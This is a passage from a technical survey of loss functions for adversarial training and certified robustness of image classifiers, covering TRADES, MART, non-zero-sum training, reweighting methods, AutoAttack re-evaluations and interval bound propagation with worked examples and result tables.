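TRADES has a smaller advantage in other comparisons. On handwritten digits at a limit of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues themselves measured 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for Mądry's objective. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found TRADES up to five points ahead on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, but level on a subset of ImageNet, with 82.28% against 82.25%. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tuning the weight decay improved results with the plain objective by more than switching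 to TRADES did in any of these comparisons.

The loss probably accounts for at most three of the nine points that separate TRADES from Mądry's original CIFAR-10 network. The rest comes from training choices that would have helped the older loss too.

### A distribution where the cost is inherent

Both objectives leave clean accuracy well below the roughly 95% that ordinary training reaches on CIFAR-10. Researchers disagree about whether any method could avoid this drop.

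*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no classifier can be both robust and almost perfectly accurate. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d very noisy ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each noisy feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

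Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. Any single noisy feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

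No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this data. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. In 100 typical examples, the strong feature is misleading in five, and the classifier can make only one mistake, so in at least four of those five it must follow the noisy features instead of the strong one. Now suppose an attacker takes the 95 examples in which the strong feature is right and shifts the noisy features to contradict it. These examples now look exactly like the five, so the classifier again follows the noisy features at least four times out of five, and it gets at most 19 of the 95 right. The general theorem is that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

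More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues believe that something similar happens with photographs, where networks gain accuracy from faint patterns that attackers can easily reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when examples were plentiful.

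### Are the classes in real photographs far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues replied that real photographs are not like this. For each photograph, they found the nearest one with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
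| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures from the last two. Every distance is more than twice the usual limit, so two pictures from different classes can't be altered into the same picture within that limit.

They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the closest. A clean cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. The theorem does not apply to the distribution by Tsipras and colleagues because its classes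 overlap.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weak evidence that it applies. Two different photographs nearly always differ a good deal in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, even when they show the same kind of object. A sample from Tsipras's distribution would pass the same test, although accuracy and robustness conflict there. With 10,000 noisy features, even the closest pair among 50,000 examples would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, while ε is 0.06. We therefore can't tell from distances within a finite sample whether the underlying classes overlap. Yang and colleagues concede that their results do not establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets.

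Even if the perfect classifier exists, building it requires knowing the distance from a picture to every possible picture of a cat, which no training set provides. Their experiments suggest that current methods fail at this step. The CIFAR-10 network trained on Mądry's objective classified 99.84% of clean training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of clean test pictures, and under attack the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. For a TRADES network trained on house numbers, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean pictures and from 54.37% to 62.41% under ten-step PGD. Because both accuracies rose, the network without dropout had not reached any strict limit that may exist for that dataset.

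### Later evidence

Later theory has confirmed the trade-off in simple models. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Javanmard and colleagues worked it out exactly for linear models, with limits that apply to every algorithm. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for simplified transformers that classify points from Gaussian clusters, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

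Other explanations attribute the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness to limits in the classifier or the training data. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed that the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. This is consistent with Mądry's finding that a network must be much larger to resist strong attacks than to classify clean pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead emphasizes how much training data is needed to learn a robust classifier that works on new pictures.

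In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found direct evidence that adversarial training sacrifices some accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but could misclassify after a perturbation of a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training attack on only those images hardly changed robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

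Newer losses have recovered a little of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. One by Al-Najjar and colleagues, which takes its targets from an ordinarily trained network, reached 86.33% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.56% under AutoAttack, better than TRADES on both. The same architecture without adversarial training scored 95.11% on clean images, and neither the theorems nor the experiments so far show how much of the remaining gap of about nine points a better method could close.

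## Later losses for adversarial training

Even when trained with TRADES, a ResNet-18 loses about eleven points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and classifies only half of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Most later losses keep the search for adversarial examples and change how the network learns from them. Some researchers instead argue that the search maximises the wrong quantity.

### When a higher loss is not a mistake

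In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) showed that the usual attack, which maximises cross-entropy, can fail even when it finds the exact maximum. In an example like theirs, a network has ten classes and an attacker can alter a picture of a cat in two ways. The first alteration gives the cat a probability of 0.101 and every other class slightly less than 0.1. The network still classifies the picture correctly, but the cross-entropy is 2.29. The second gives the cat 0.49 and the dog 0.51, so the classification is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first alteration and misses the adversarial example.

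A cross-entropy loss between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes, can belong to a right or a wrong prediction. If the loss is below log 2, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is right. If the loss is above log K, the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class has more and the prediction is wrong. The ambiguous range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and extends to 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

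Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never smaller than the error count, so a defender who lowers its average also limits the errors. The attacker raises this same upper bound, which may not cause any errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this argument and its consequence, that training on such perturbations does not guarantee better robustness.

The effect of the attack's loss varies between adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein attacked Mądry's network with cross-entropy and with the targeted logit difference, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 44.75% and 44.28%. For the early-stopped network by Rice and colleagues, accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower with the targeted logit difference than with cross-entropy.

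### Different goals for attacker and defender

Mądry's objective is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker raises exactly the loss that the defender lowers. Robey and colleagues give the two sides different quantities. The attacker solves

max over wrong classes j and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

and the defender lowers cross-entropy at the δ that the attacker found. The attacker's quantity is the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. In the example it is −0.01 for the flat output and +0.04 for the other, so the attacker now makes the right choice. If the true maximum is zero or less, no adversarial example exists.

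The training program runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the most successful one. On CIFAR-10 that means nine attacks per picture, so with ten steps per attack, each batch takes about 91 forward and backward passes instead of 11. On CIFAR-100 it would take about 991.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without extra data and ran five attacks on each, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks for each network's best and last checkpoints.

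| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| Non-zero-sum, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| Non-zero-sum, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Plain adversarial training loses 4.2 points between its best checkpoint and its last, while the ten-step non-zero-sum version loses 0.2. Robey and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between loss and error causes robust overfitting. Their method avoids it in this experiment, but the cause is less certain. Robust overfitting also looks like a failure to generalise, and nine attacks per picture may make the training pictures harder to memorise.

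The robust accuracies are unremarkable. The five attacks did not include the full AutoAttack, and the baselines are weak. In Al-Najjar's experiments on the same architecture, even plain adversarial training reached higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the best non-zero-sum network did here under weaker tests.

Used as a test attack with 30 steps, the margin objective came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks from RobustBench. AutoAttack's targeted attack, also limited to 30 steps, came at least as close on all nine, so aiming at each wrong class in turn probably matters more than the exact formula.

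### Giving difficult pictures more weight

During training, a network misclassifies some clean pictures, and TRADES gives these the same weight as the others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether misclassified pictures should be treated differently. They trained a small network adversarially until it classified 87% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly. When they retrained the network and left only the other 13% unaltered, its robustness fell sharply. Leaving the same number of correctly classified pictures unaltered made little difference. Adding a KL term for the misclassified pictures helped more than adding it for the others.

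Their method, MART, puts this into one loss:

L = −log p′_y − log(1 − largest wrong p′) + λ · (1 − p_y) · KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p is the network's output for the clean picture and p′ is its output for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second penalises the probability given to the most likely wrong class. The third is the stability term from TRADES, which gets more weight when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the clean picture.

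If λ = 5 and an attack changes a clean output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the KL divergence is 0.24 and its weight is 0.1, so the last term adds 0.12 to the loss. For a misclassified picture whose output changes from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the KL divergence is only 0.16, but its weight is 0.7, so the term adds 0.55.

MART needs about as many passes through the network as TRADES, since both use the clean picture and its altered version in each weight update. MART's best checkpoint had 84.17% clean accuracy and 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD on a 34-layer wide residual network with width factor 10, trained without extra data. TRADES had 84.22% and 56.40%, and plain adversarial training had 87.30% and 52.68%. MART also passed the usual checks for masked gradients, including a test with SPSA.

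Max-margin training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in *MMA Training*, varies the attack instead of the weight. It gives each correctly classified picture its own perturbation limit, based on the picture's distance from the decision boundary, and trains the network on the picture altered to that limit. For a misclassified picture, the loss is plain cross-entropy on the clean version. Individual limits are meant to avoid two problems with a single fixed limit, which can be too large for pictures near the boundary and too small for those far away.

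A third design uses the difficulty of the attack to set the weights. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from the observation that networks large enough to fit all the clean training pictures still could not fit their adversarial versions in 100 passes through the data. If capacity is scarce, the argument goes, the network should spend it on pictures near a decision boundary. The method counts the PGD steps κ, out of a maximum K, for which the network still answers correctly, and multiplies the picture's adversarial loss by

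w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

With λ = 0 and a ten-step attack, a picture gets a weight of 0.98 if the network first misclassifies it after three steps, 0.5 if after five, and 0.02 if after seven. The program then rescales the weights in each batch. The weighting adds almost no computation because the program can count the steps during the attack it already runs.

The same paper warns that the count is not very informative early in training, when the boundaries are still poor, and allows an initial period with equal weights. The weighting is still risky later, because a picture with a weight of 0.02 has almost no influence on the network until it becomes easy to attack again.

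### What AutoAttack left of the gains

Multiplying the logits by ten was enough to remove the gain from geometry-aware training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the method on CIFAR-10 alone, using a wide residual network. Its clean accuracy was 85.49%, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training. When the attack multiplied the logits by ten, the geometry-aware network's accuracy fell to 43.89%, while the plain network's rose to 52.61% because the scaling weakened the attack on it. Running PGD for 200 steps barely lowered the geometry-aware network's accuracy, so the common check of adding steps would not have revealed the problem.

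Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling the logits restores the gradient. But these logits were too small to cause the rounding that protects networks trained at a high temperature. They were probably so close together that all the wrong classes influenced the attack about equally. Multiplying them by ten focuses the attack on the wrong class with the highest logit. The network's output is flat, as in the cat example, so cross-entropy is a poor guide to mistakes.

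The original geometry-aware results also included a network with 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its training used extra images with machine-generated labels. Carmon and colleagues had already reached 59.53% with such images and the TRADES loss, without reweighting.

Max-margin training shows a similar pattern. Its published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47.18%, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 50.12%. The logit-difference attack left it at 50.26% when untargeted and 41.74% when targeted, so almost the whole drop came from trying the wrong classes one by one. The network's clean accuracy was 84.36%, and Mądry's older network had higher accuracy both with and without an attack. When the attack was instead limited by the total distance between the original and altered pictures, Croce and Hein measured 66.09%, close to the published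 66.18%.

These results come from networks trained in different ways. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using ten-step attacks, early stopping and no extra data, and averaged three runs. The smaller network is a variant of ResNet-18, and the larger has 34 layers and width 10. MAIL, another reweighting method, bases its weights on the gap between the correct class's probability and the largest probability among the wrong classes. SOVR is Kanai's own loss.

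| Training | Smaller: clean | Smaller: AutoAttack | Larger: clean | Larger: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 81.6% | 48.0% | 85.6% | 51.9% |
| MART | 78.3% | 46.9% | 81.5% | 50.4% |
| Max-margin | 85.5% | 37.2% | 87.8% | 43.1% |
| Geometry-aware | 78.7% | 37.7% | 83.0% | 41.8% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% | 82.2% | 43.3% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.8% | 84.2% | 52.9% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
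| SOVR with TRADES | 81.4% | 49.8% | 83.1% | 53.3% |

MART's lead of about six points under PGD on the larger architecture became a deficit of 1.5 points, and its clean accuracy was four points lower. It still beat plain adversarial training by 1.3 points on house numbers and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. The geometry-aware method, MAIL, and max-margin training lost between 8 and 11 points of robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 networks, though max-margin training gained clean accuracy.

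To find out why, Kanai and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead over the next highest logit on adversarial training pictures. Plain adversarial training produced two groups, with large leads on easy pictures and small leads on difficult ones. The reweighted networks had a single group near zero. Reweighting had lowered the leads on the easy pictures, making them vulnerable too, without raising the leads on the difficult ones.

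A small lead for the correct class's logit matters less if it shrinks slowly as the image changes, so Kanai and colleagues compared each lead with the size of the logits' gradients. By this measure, most reweighting methods still left more images at risk than plain adversarial training did.

Their remedy is to change the shape of the loss on difficult pictures instead of its weight. The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

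L = −z_y + Σ log(1 + exp(z_k))  (sum over all classes)

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. The new loss separately pushes the correct logit above zero and each wrong logit below zero, and it keeps pushing them further. In a simplified model where training can move the logits directly, Kanai and colleagues proved that the correct logit's lead over the wrong ones eventually becomes twice as large as with cross-entropy, regardless of the weight on cross-entropy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured lead was 1.87 times as large.

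Using this loss for every picture made overfitting worse. SOVR therefore applies it only to the pictures with the smallest leads in each batch (40% of the batch for the smaller network) and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. It needs no further adversarial examples and adds negligible computation. SOVR beats plain adversarial training by 1.4 points on the smaller network and 1.2 on the larger one, and beats TRADES by 0.6 and 0.2 points respectively. A million generated training pictures raised plain adversarial training to 59.3%, although on a different architecture.

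### Taking the KL divergence apart

The stability term in TRADES changes two sets of logits at once, and its effect on each is different. Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, separated the two effects. Differentiating KL(p ‖ p′) with respect to the altered picture's logits z′ gives p′ − p. Cross-entropy has the same gradient if its targets are the clean probabilities. Differentiating with respect to a clean logit z_j gives

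p_j · Σ p_k [(z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k)]  (sum over all classes k)

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error. The KL divergence therefore trains the network in the same way as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ Σ p_j p_k [(z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k)]² − Σ p_i log p′_i

The first part is a sum over all pairs of classes, and training holds its weights p_j p_k and the altered logits fixed. In the second part, training holds the clean probabilities fixed. A developer can scale the two parts differently or change one without changing the other.

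One of the two changes Cui and colleagues made lets the squared error move both the clean logits and the altered ones. In the original form, it moves only the clean logits towards the altered ones. In distillation, where a fixed teacher supplies the first distribution, the original squared error moves neither set.

The other change is to the weights p_j p_k, which are computed from the network's output for a single picture. For an output of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the weight for the first two classes is 0.163. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) it is 0.0098, so the squared error almost disappears when the network is confident, even if it is wrong. The improved loss includes information averaged over all pictures of a class, so one unusual picture has less influence.

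A later version, the generalised KL loss, also makes the weights change more smoothly, which helps training converge for classes that a teacher network scores highly. It was also tested on ImageNet and on models that link pictures with text.

Cui and colleagues reported the best robustness on RobustBench at the time. But the networks on the leaderboard differ in size and training data as well as in loss, so ranking first does not measure how much the decoupling contributes to robustness.

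Other recent losses combine similar parts. *D2R* (2025) adds a squared error to a KL divergence and takes its targets from a second network's outputs on clean pictures. The decomposition gives a reason to add the squared error, because a KL divergence from a fixed target lacks that part. *RegMix* (2025) instead uses KL terms in both directions between two adversarial predictions for the same picture that come from different starting points.

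### A quadratic upper bound

The quadratic upper bound aims to get more out of cheap attacks. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derived it from the shape of cross-entropy. Let z be the clean logits, z′ the altered ones, and d = z′ − z the change. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − t, where t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its curvature is never more than ½ in any direction, a value it reaches when two classes have half the probability each. A curve that starts with a known slope and bends by no more than ½ can't rise above

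L = CE(z) + d · (p − t) + ¼‖d‖²

For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the clean loss is 0.408 and the slope is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Suppose an attack changes the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The slope term is then 0.503 and the squared term is 0.375. Adding these to the clean loss gives a bound of 1.29, while the true loss on the altered picture is 1.18.

The first term promotes clean accuracy. The second is positive when the logits move in the direction that raises the loss. The third penalises any movement of the logits and is the penalty from adversarial logit pairing with a fixed factor of ¼.

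Minimising an upper bound on the loss is not obviously better than minimising the loss itself, which is already available. The benefit more likely comes from the added pressure to keep the two outputs close. The bound also covers only the altered picture that the attack found, so it does not limit the loss on a worse one that a stronger attack would find.

You and Lee trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, without extra data, on one graphics card. The table compares several ways of generating the adversarial examples, each with and without the bound. The four one-step methods differ in how they start the step or choose its size.

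| Attack used in training | Clean, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with | Hours, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% → 80.24% | 48.33% → 49.91% | 2.34 → 2.64 |
| One step, random start | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% | 0.86 → 1.16 |
| One step, stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| One step, several step sizes tried | 90.02% → 87.63% | 37.22% → 41.53% | 1.05 → 1.35 |
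| One step, start from an earlier perturbation | 81.48% → 80.45% | 48.41% → 48.35% | 0.89 → 1.19 |

With ten-step PGD, the bound raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points, bringing it close to that of TRADES, which reached 50.16% robust accuracy and 82.11% clean accuracy after 3.50 hours of training. With N-FGSM, the bound raises robust accuracy by 1.8 points in 0.12 hours. But starting each search from a perturbation found earlier gives 48.41% robust accuracy in 0.89 hours with the ordinary loss, which is higher than N-FGSM with the bound.

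Some of the gains under PGD vanish under AutoAttack here as well. For a one-step method that starts from perturbations shared by many pictures, the bound raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.59% to 53.51%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.75% to 47.76%.

With random starts, the bound lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by nearly 5. You and Lee attribute this to poor adversarial examples, which cause the loss to smooth the wrong regions. They also tried starting with the bound and gradually moving to the ordinary adversarial loss. With ten-step PGD, this gave 82.78% clean accuracy and 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than with plain adversarial training.

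### What the theory guarantees

In ordinary classification, cross-entropy is a consistent loss, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, bringing the loss close to its minimum also brings the error close to its minimum. This can fail when there is an attacker. Robey and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues, who argued that every convex loss, including cross-entropy, lacks a closely related property when the model is linear. Awasthi and colleagues have since challenged that argument and extended the analysis to other models.

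A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a picture is labeled +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A classifier that scores 0.01 everywhere near the picture is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and its average logistic loss is 0.693. A second classifier scores 0.01 at some points within the attack limit and −0.01 at others. An attacker can always pick a point with the wrong sign, so this classifier is wrong every time under attack, yet its loss is only 0.698.

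A loss that levels off separates the two cases. Let it be 1 for any score on the wrong side of zero, 0 for a score of at least 1 on the right side, and a straight line between them. A constant score of 1 then has an average loss of 0.5, while the classifier with mixed signs has a loss of 1. For suitable smooth losses of this kind, a consistency bound makes the link exact. In its simplest form it is

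error under attack − lowest possible error ≤ Γ(adversarial loss − lowest possible loss)

where both minima are over a stated family of models, and Γ is a function that shrinks to zero along with its argument.

Applying this bound to a trained network would require two numbers that nobody knows: the network's loss at the worst permitted change to each picture, averaged over all possible pictures, and the lowest such loss that any network in the family could reach. PGD on a test set only estimates the first, and usually underestimates it. Even a network that reached the lowest loss might have a high error, because the bound only compares a network with the best one in its family.

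Lower bounds on the best achievable error do not depend on the loss. If two pictures with different labels are at most 2ε apart, some altered picture is within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Suppose 40 pictures out of 1,000 form 20 separate pairs like this. Every classifier then fails on at least 20 of them under attack, an error of at least 2%. According to Yang's measurements, the CIFAR-10 training set contains no such pair until ε reaches about 27/255. The bound is therefore zero at the usual ε of 8/255, but training may still be unable to get close to zero error.

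*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also gives a guarantee for an individual network, but for a different quantity, the share of randomly altered inputs that the network gets right. Its training loss raises a lower bound on that share by pushing two probability distributions apart. The bound relies on every mistake having some minimum loss, so that a low average loss allows few mistakes. With plain cross-entropy that minimum is 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 over the random changes would mean that at most about 10% of them cause errors. But an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. A network that fails on one change in a million would score almost perfectly on this measure, and PGD might still find that change.

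## Losses built from provable bounds

A PGD attack can miss an adversarial example even on a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because it lowers the loss only at the points its attack finds. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss over every permitted change.

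### Cross-entropy on worst-case logits

Suppose the cat picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, and a calculation proves that no permitted change can move any of them by more than 0.4. In the worst case this bound allows, the cat logit falls to 1.6 while dog rises to 1.4 and frog to 0.4. Cat is still highest, so the network must classify every permitted version of the picture correctly. If the bound were 0.6, the worst case would be 1.4 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0.6 for frog, and the proof would fail.

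The certified loss is cross-entropy on these worst-case logits. It is 0.75 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, compared with 0.41 on the clean picture. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, and it rises whenever a wrong class's logit increases relative to the correct class's. The certified loss is therefore at least as high as the loss at any permitted input.

Since cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, always means a correct answer, a certified loss that low proves that no permitted change can fool the network. An equally low loss under PGD would show only that the attack had found nothing worse. (The proof can also succeed at a somewhat higher loss, as it does at 0.75.)

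### Interval bound propagation

To get these bounds, Gowal and colleagues used interval bound propagation, or IBP, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For a linear unit with weights w and constant b, it computes the centre and the radius of the output range:

centre = w·μ + b

radius = Σ |w_i| r_i

where μ holds the centres of the inputs and r_i is the radius of input i. With weights of (2, −1), no constant, an input of (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius is (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3. The output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Both ends are attainable, the lower one at (0.4, 0.6) and the upper one at (0.6, 0.4), so for a single unit the range is exact. A ReLU turns any negative end of a range into zero and leaves a positive one alone.

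The ranges become too wide when later layers combine units that share inputs. Suppose a second unit has weights of (2, 1), so its range is 1.2 to 1.8, and the next layer subtracts the first unit from the second. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 to 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. But the difference is twice the second input, so its true range is 0.8 to 1.2. It could reach 0.4 only if the first input were 0.4 for one unit and 0.6 for the other. After two layers, the computed range is already three times as wide as the true one, and according to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), the error grows exponentially with depth.

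Gowal and colleagues avoided some of this error by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the cat's logit is the sum of the two units above and the dog's is the second unit alone. Bounding the two logits separately allows the cat's to be as much as 0.4 below the dog's. Subtracting the dog's formula from the cat's before computing bounds leaves only the first unit, which is never below 0.2, so the cat's logit is always at least 0.2 higher.

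For a normally trained network, the bounds are too loose to prove anything. Training on the bounds changes the network so that they become tight. The radius grows with the absolute size of the weights, so minimising the loss keeps weights small wherever the picture can be classified without large ones. In a model with a single linear layer, the certified loss is the same formula that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for adversarial training of logistic regression.

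Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two forward passes, and no search is necessary. But training on them from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues used

L = κ · CE(clean logits) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case logits)

and lowered κ gradually from 1 to ½ while raising ε from zero to its final value. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with a proof, from 21.78% to 32.04%.

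Tighter bounds often don't improve training. Mao and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP, which replaces some of the intervals with more precise linear bounds. The share of pictures it certified was 1.1 percentage points higher than plain IBP's at 2/255 but 2.7 points lower at 8/255. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so it is harder to minimise.

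### Between the adversarial loss and the interval loss

The adversarial loss underestimates the worst case, and the interval loss overestimates it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, studied losses that move continuously from one to the other as a coefficient α goes from 0 to 1. They call such losses expressive. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

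L = (1 − α) · L_adversarial + α · L_interval

CC-IBP averages the logit differences before computing cross-entropy, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. SABR, an earlier method that also qualifies, finds an adversarial example with PGD and computes interval bounds over a small box around that point instead of the whole permitted region.

Raising α makes the network easier to verify but lowers its clean accuracy. If α is too small, even a verifier that uses a lot of compute can prove little. Interval bounds take little compute and are enough for a proof when α is too large, but the network then gets many clean pictures wrong. Certified accuracy is usually highest in between. De Palma and colleagues found that MTL-IBP balanced the two best with an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for a limit of 2/255, and about 0.5 for 8/255, where verifiers are less effective and training must do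 more to make the network verifiable.

A weight of α = 0.01 can still have a noticeable effect because the interval loss can be very large. If the adversarial loss is 0.5 and the interval loss is 20, MTL-IBP gives 0.495 + 0.2, or about 0.70. Exp-IBP gives 0.52 with the same α and needs an α of about 0.1 to reach 0.72. This is consistent with the finding that Exp-IBP's best α at 2/255 is near 0.1.

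With a small α, however, a low training loss no longer proves robustness in practice. If the total loss is L, the interval loss can be as high as L/α, so with α = 0.01 the total would have to fall below 0.007 to guarantee anything. A complete verifier has to supply the proof after training. When the verifier cannot determine whether a ReLU is on or off, it can split the problem into those two cases and bound each more tightly. The number of cases can double with every split, so the verifier stops after a time limit and counts the picture as unproved if it hasn't finished.

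Mao and colleagues measured how many more images a complete verifier certifies than interval bounds alone at a perturbation size of 2/255. For a network trained with plain IBP, the verifier raised the certified share from 54.22% to 55.99%. For one trained with MTL-IBP, it raised the share from 0.62% to 64.41%.

Using bounds from a verifier, De Palma and colleagues found that the best networks came from losses that overestimated the true worst-case loss at a perturbation size of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. Designers of these losses had mostly assumed that the closest estimate would work best.

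### Certified, attacked and clean accuracy

For the standard comparison, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method and tuned each method's settings. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. They tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the others with both PGD and the verifier's search for counterexamples. They used different graphics cards for the two limits, so the hours are comparable only within a limit.

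| Limit | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Hours to train | Hours to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 7.8 | – |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 3.3 | 36 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 6.7 | 44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 10.0 | 75 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | 17.8 | – |
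| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 3.1 | 5 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 11.4 | 18 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 6.1 | 16 |

The zeros for adversarial training mean the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tried 500 pictures and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These networks may well be robust on many more pictures, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

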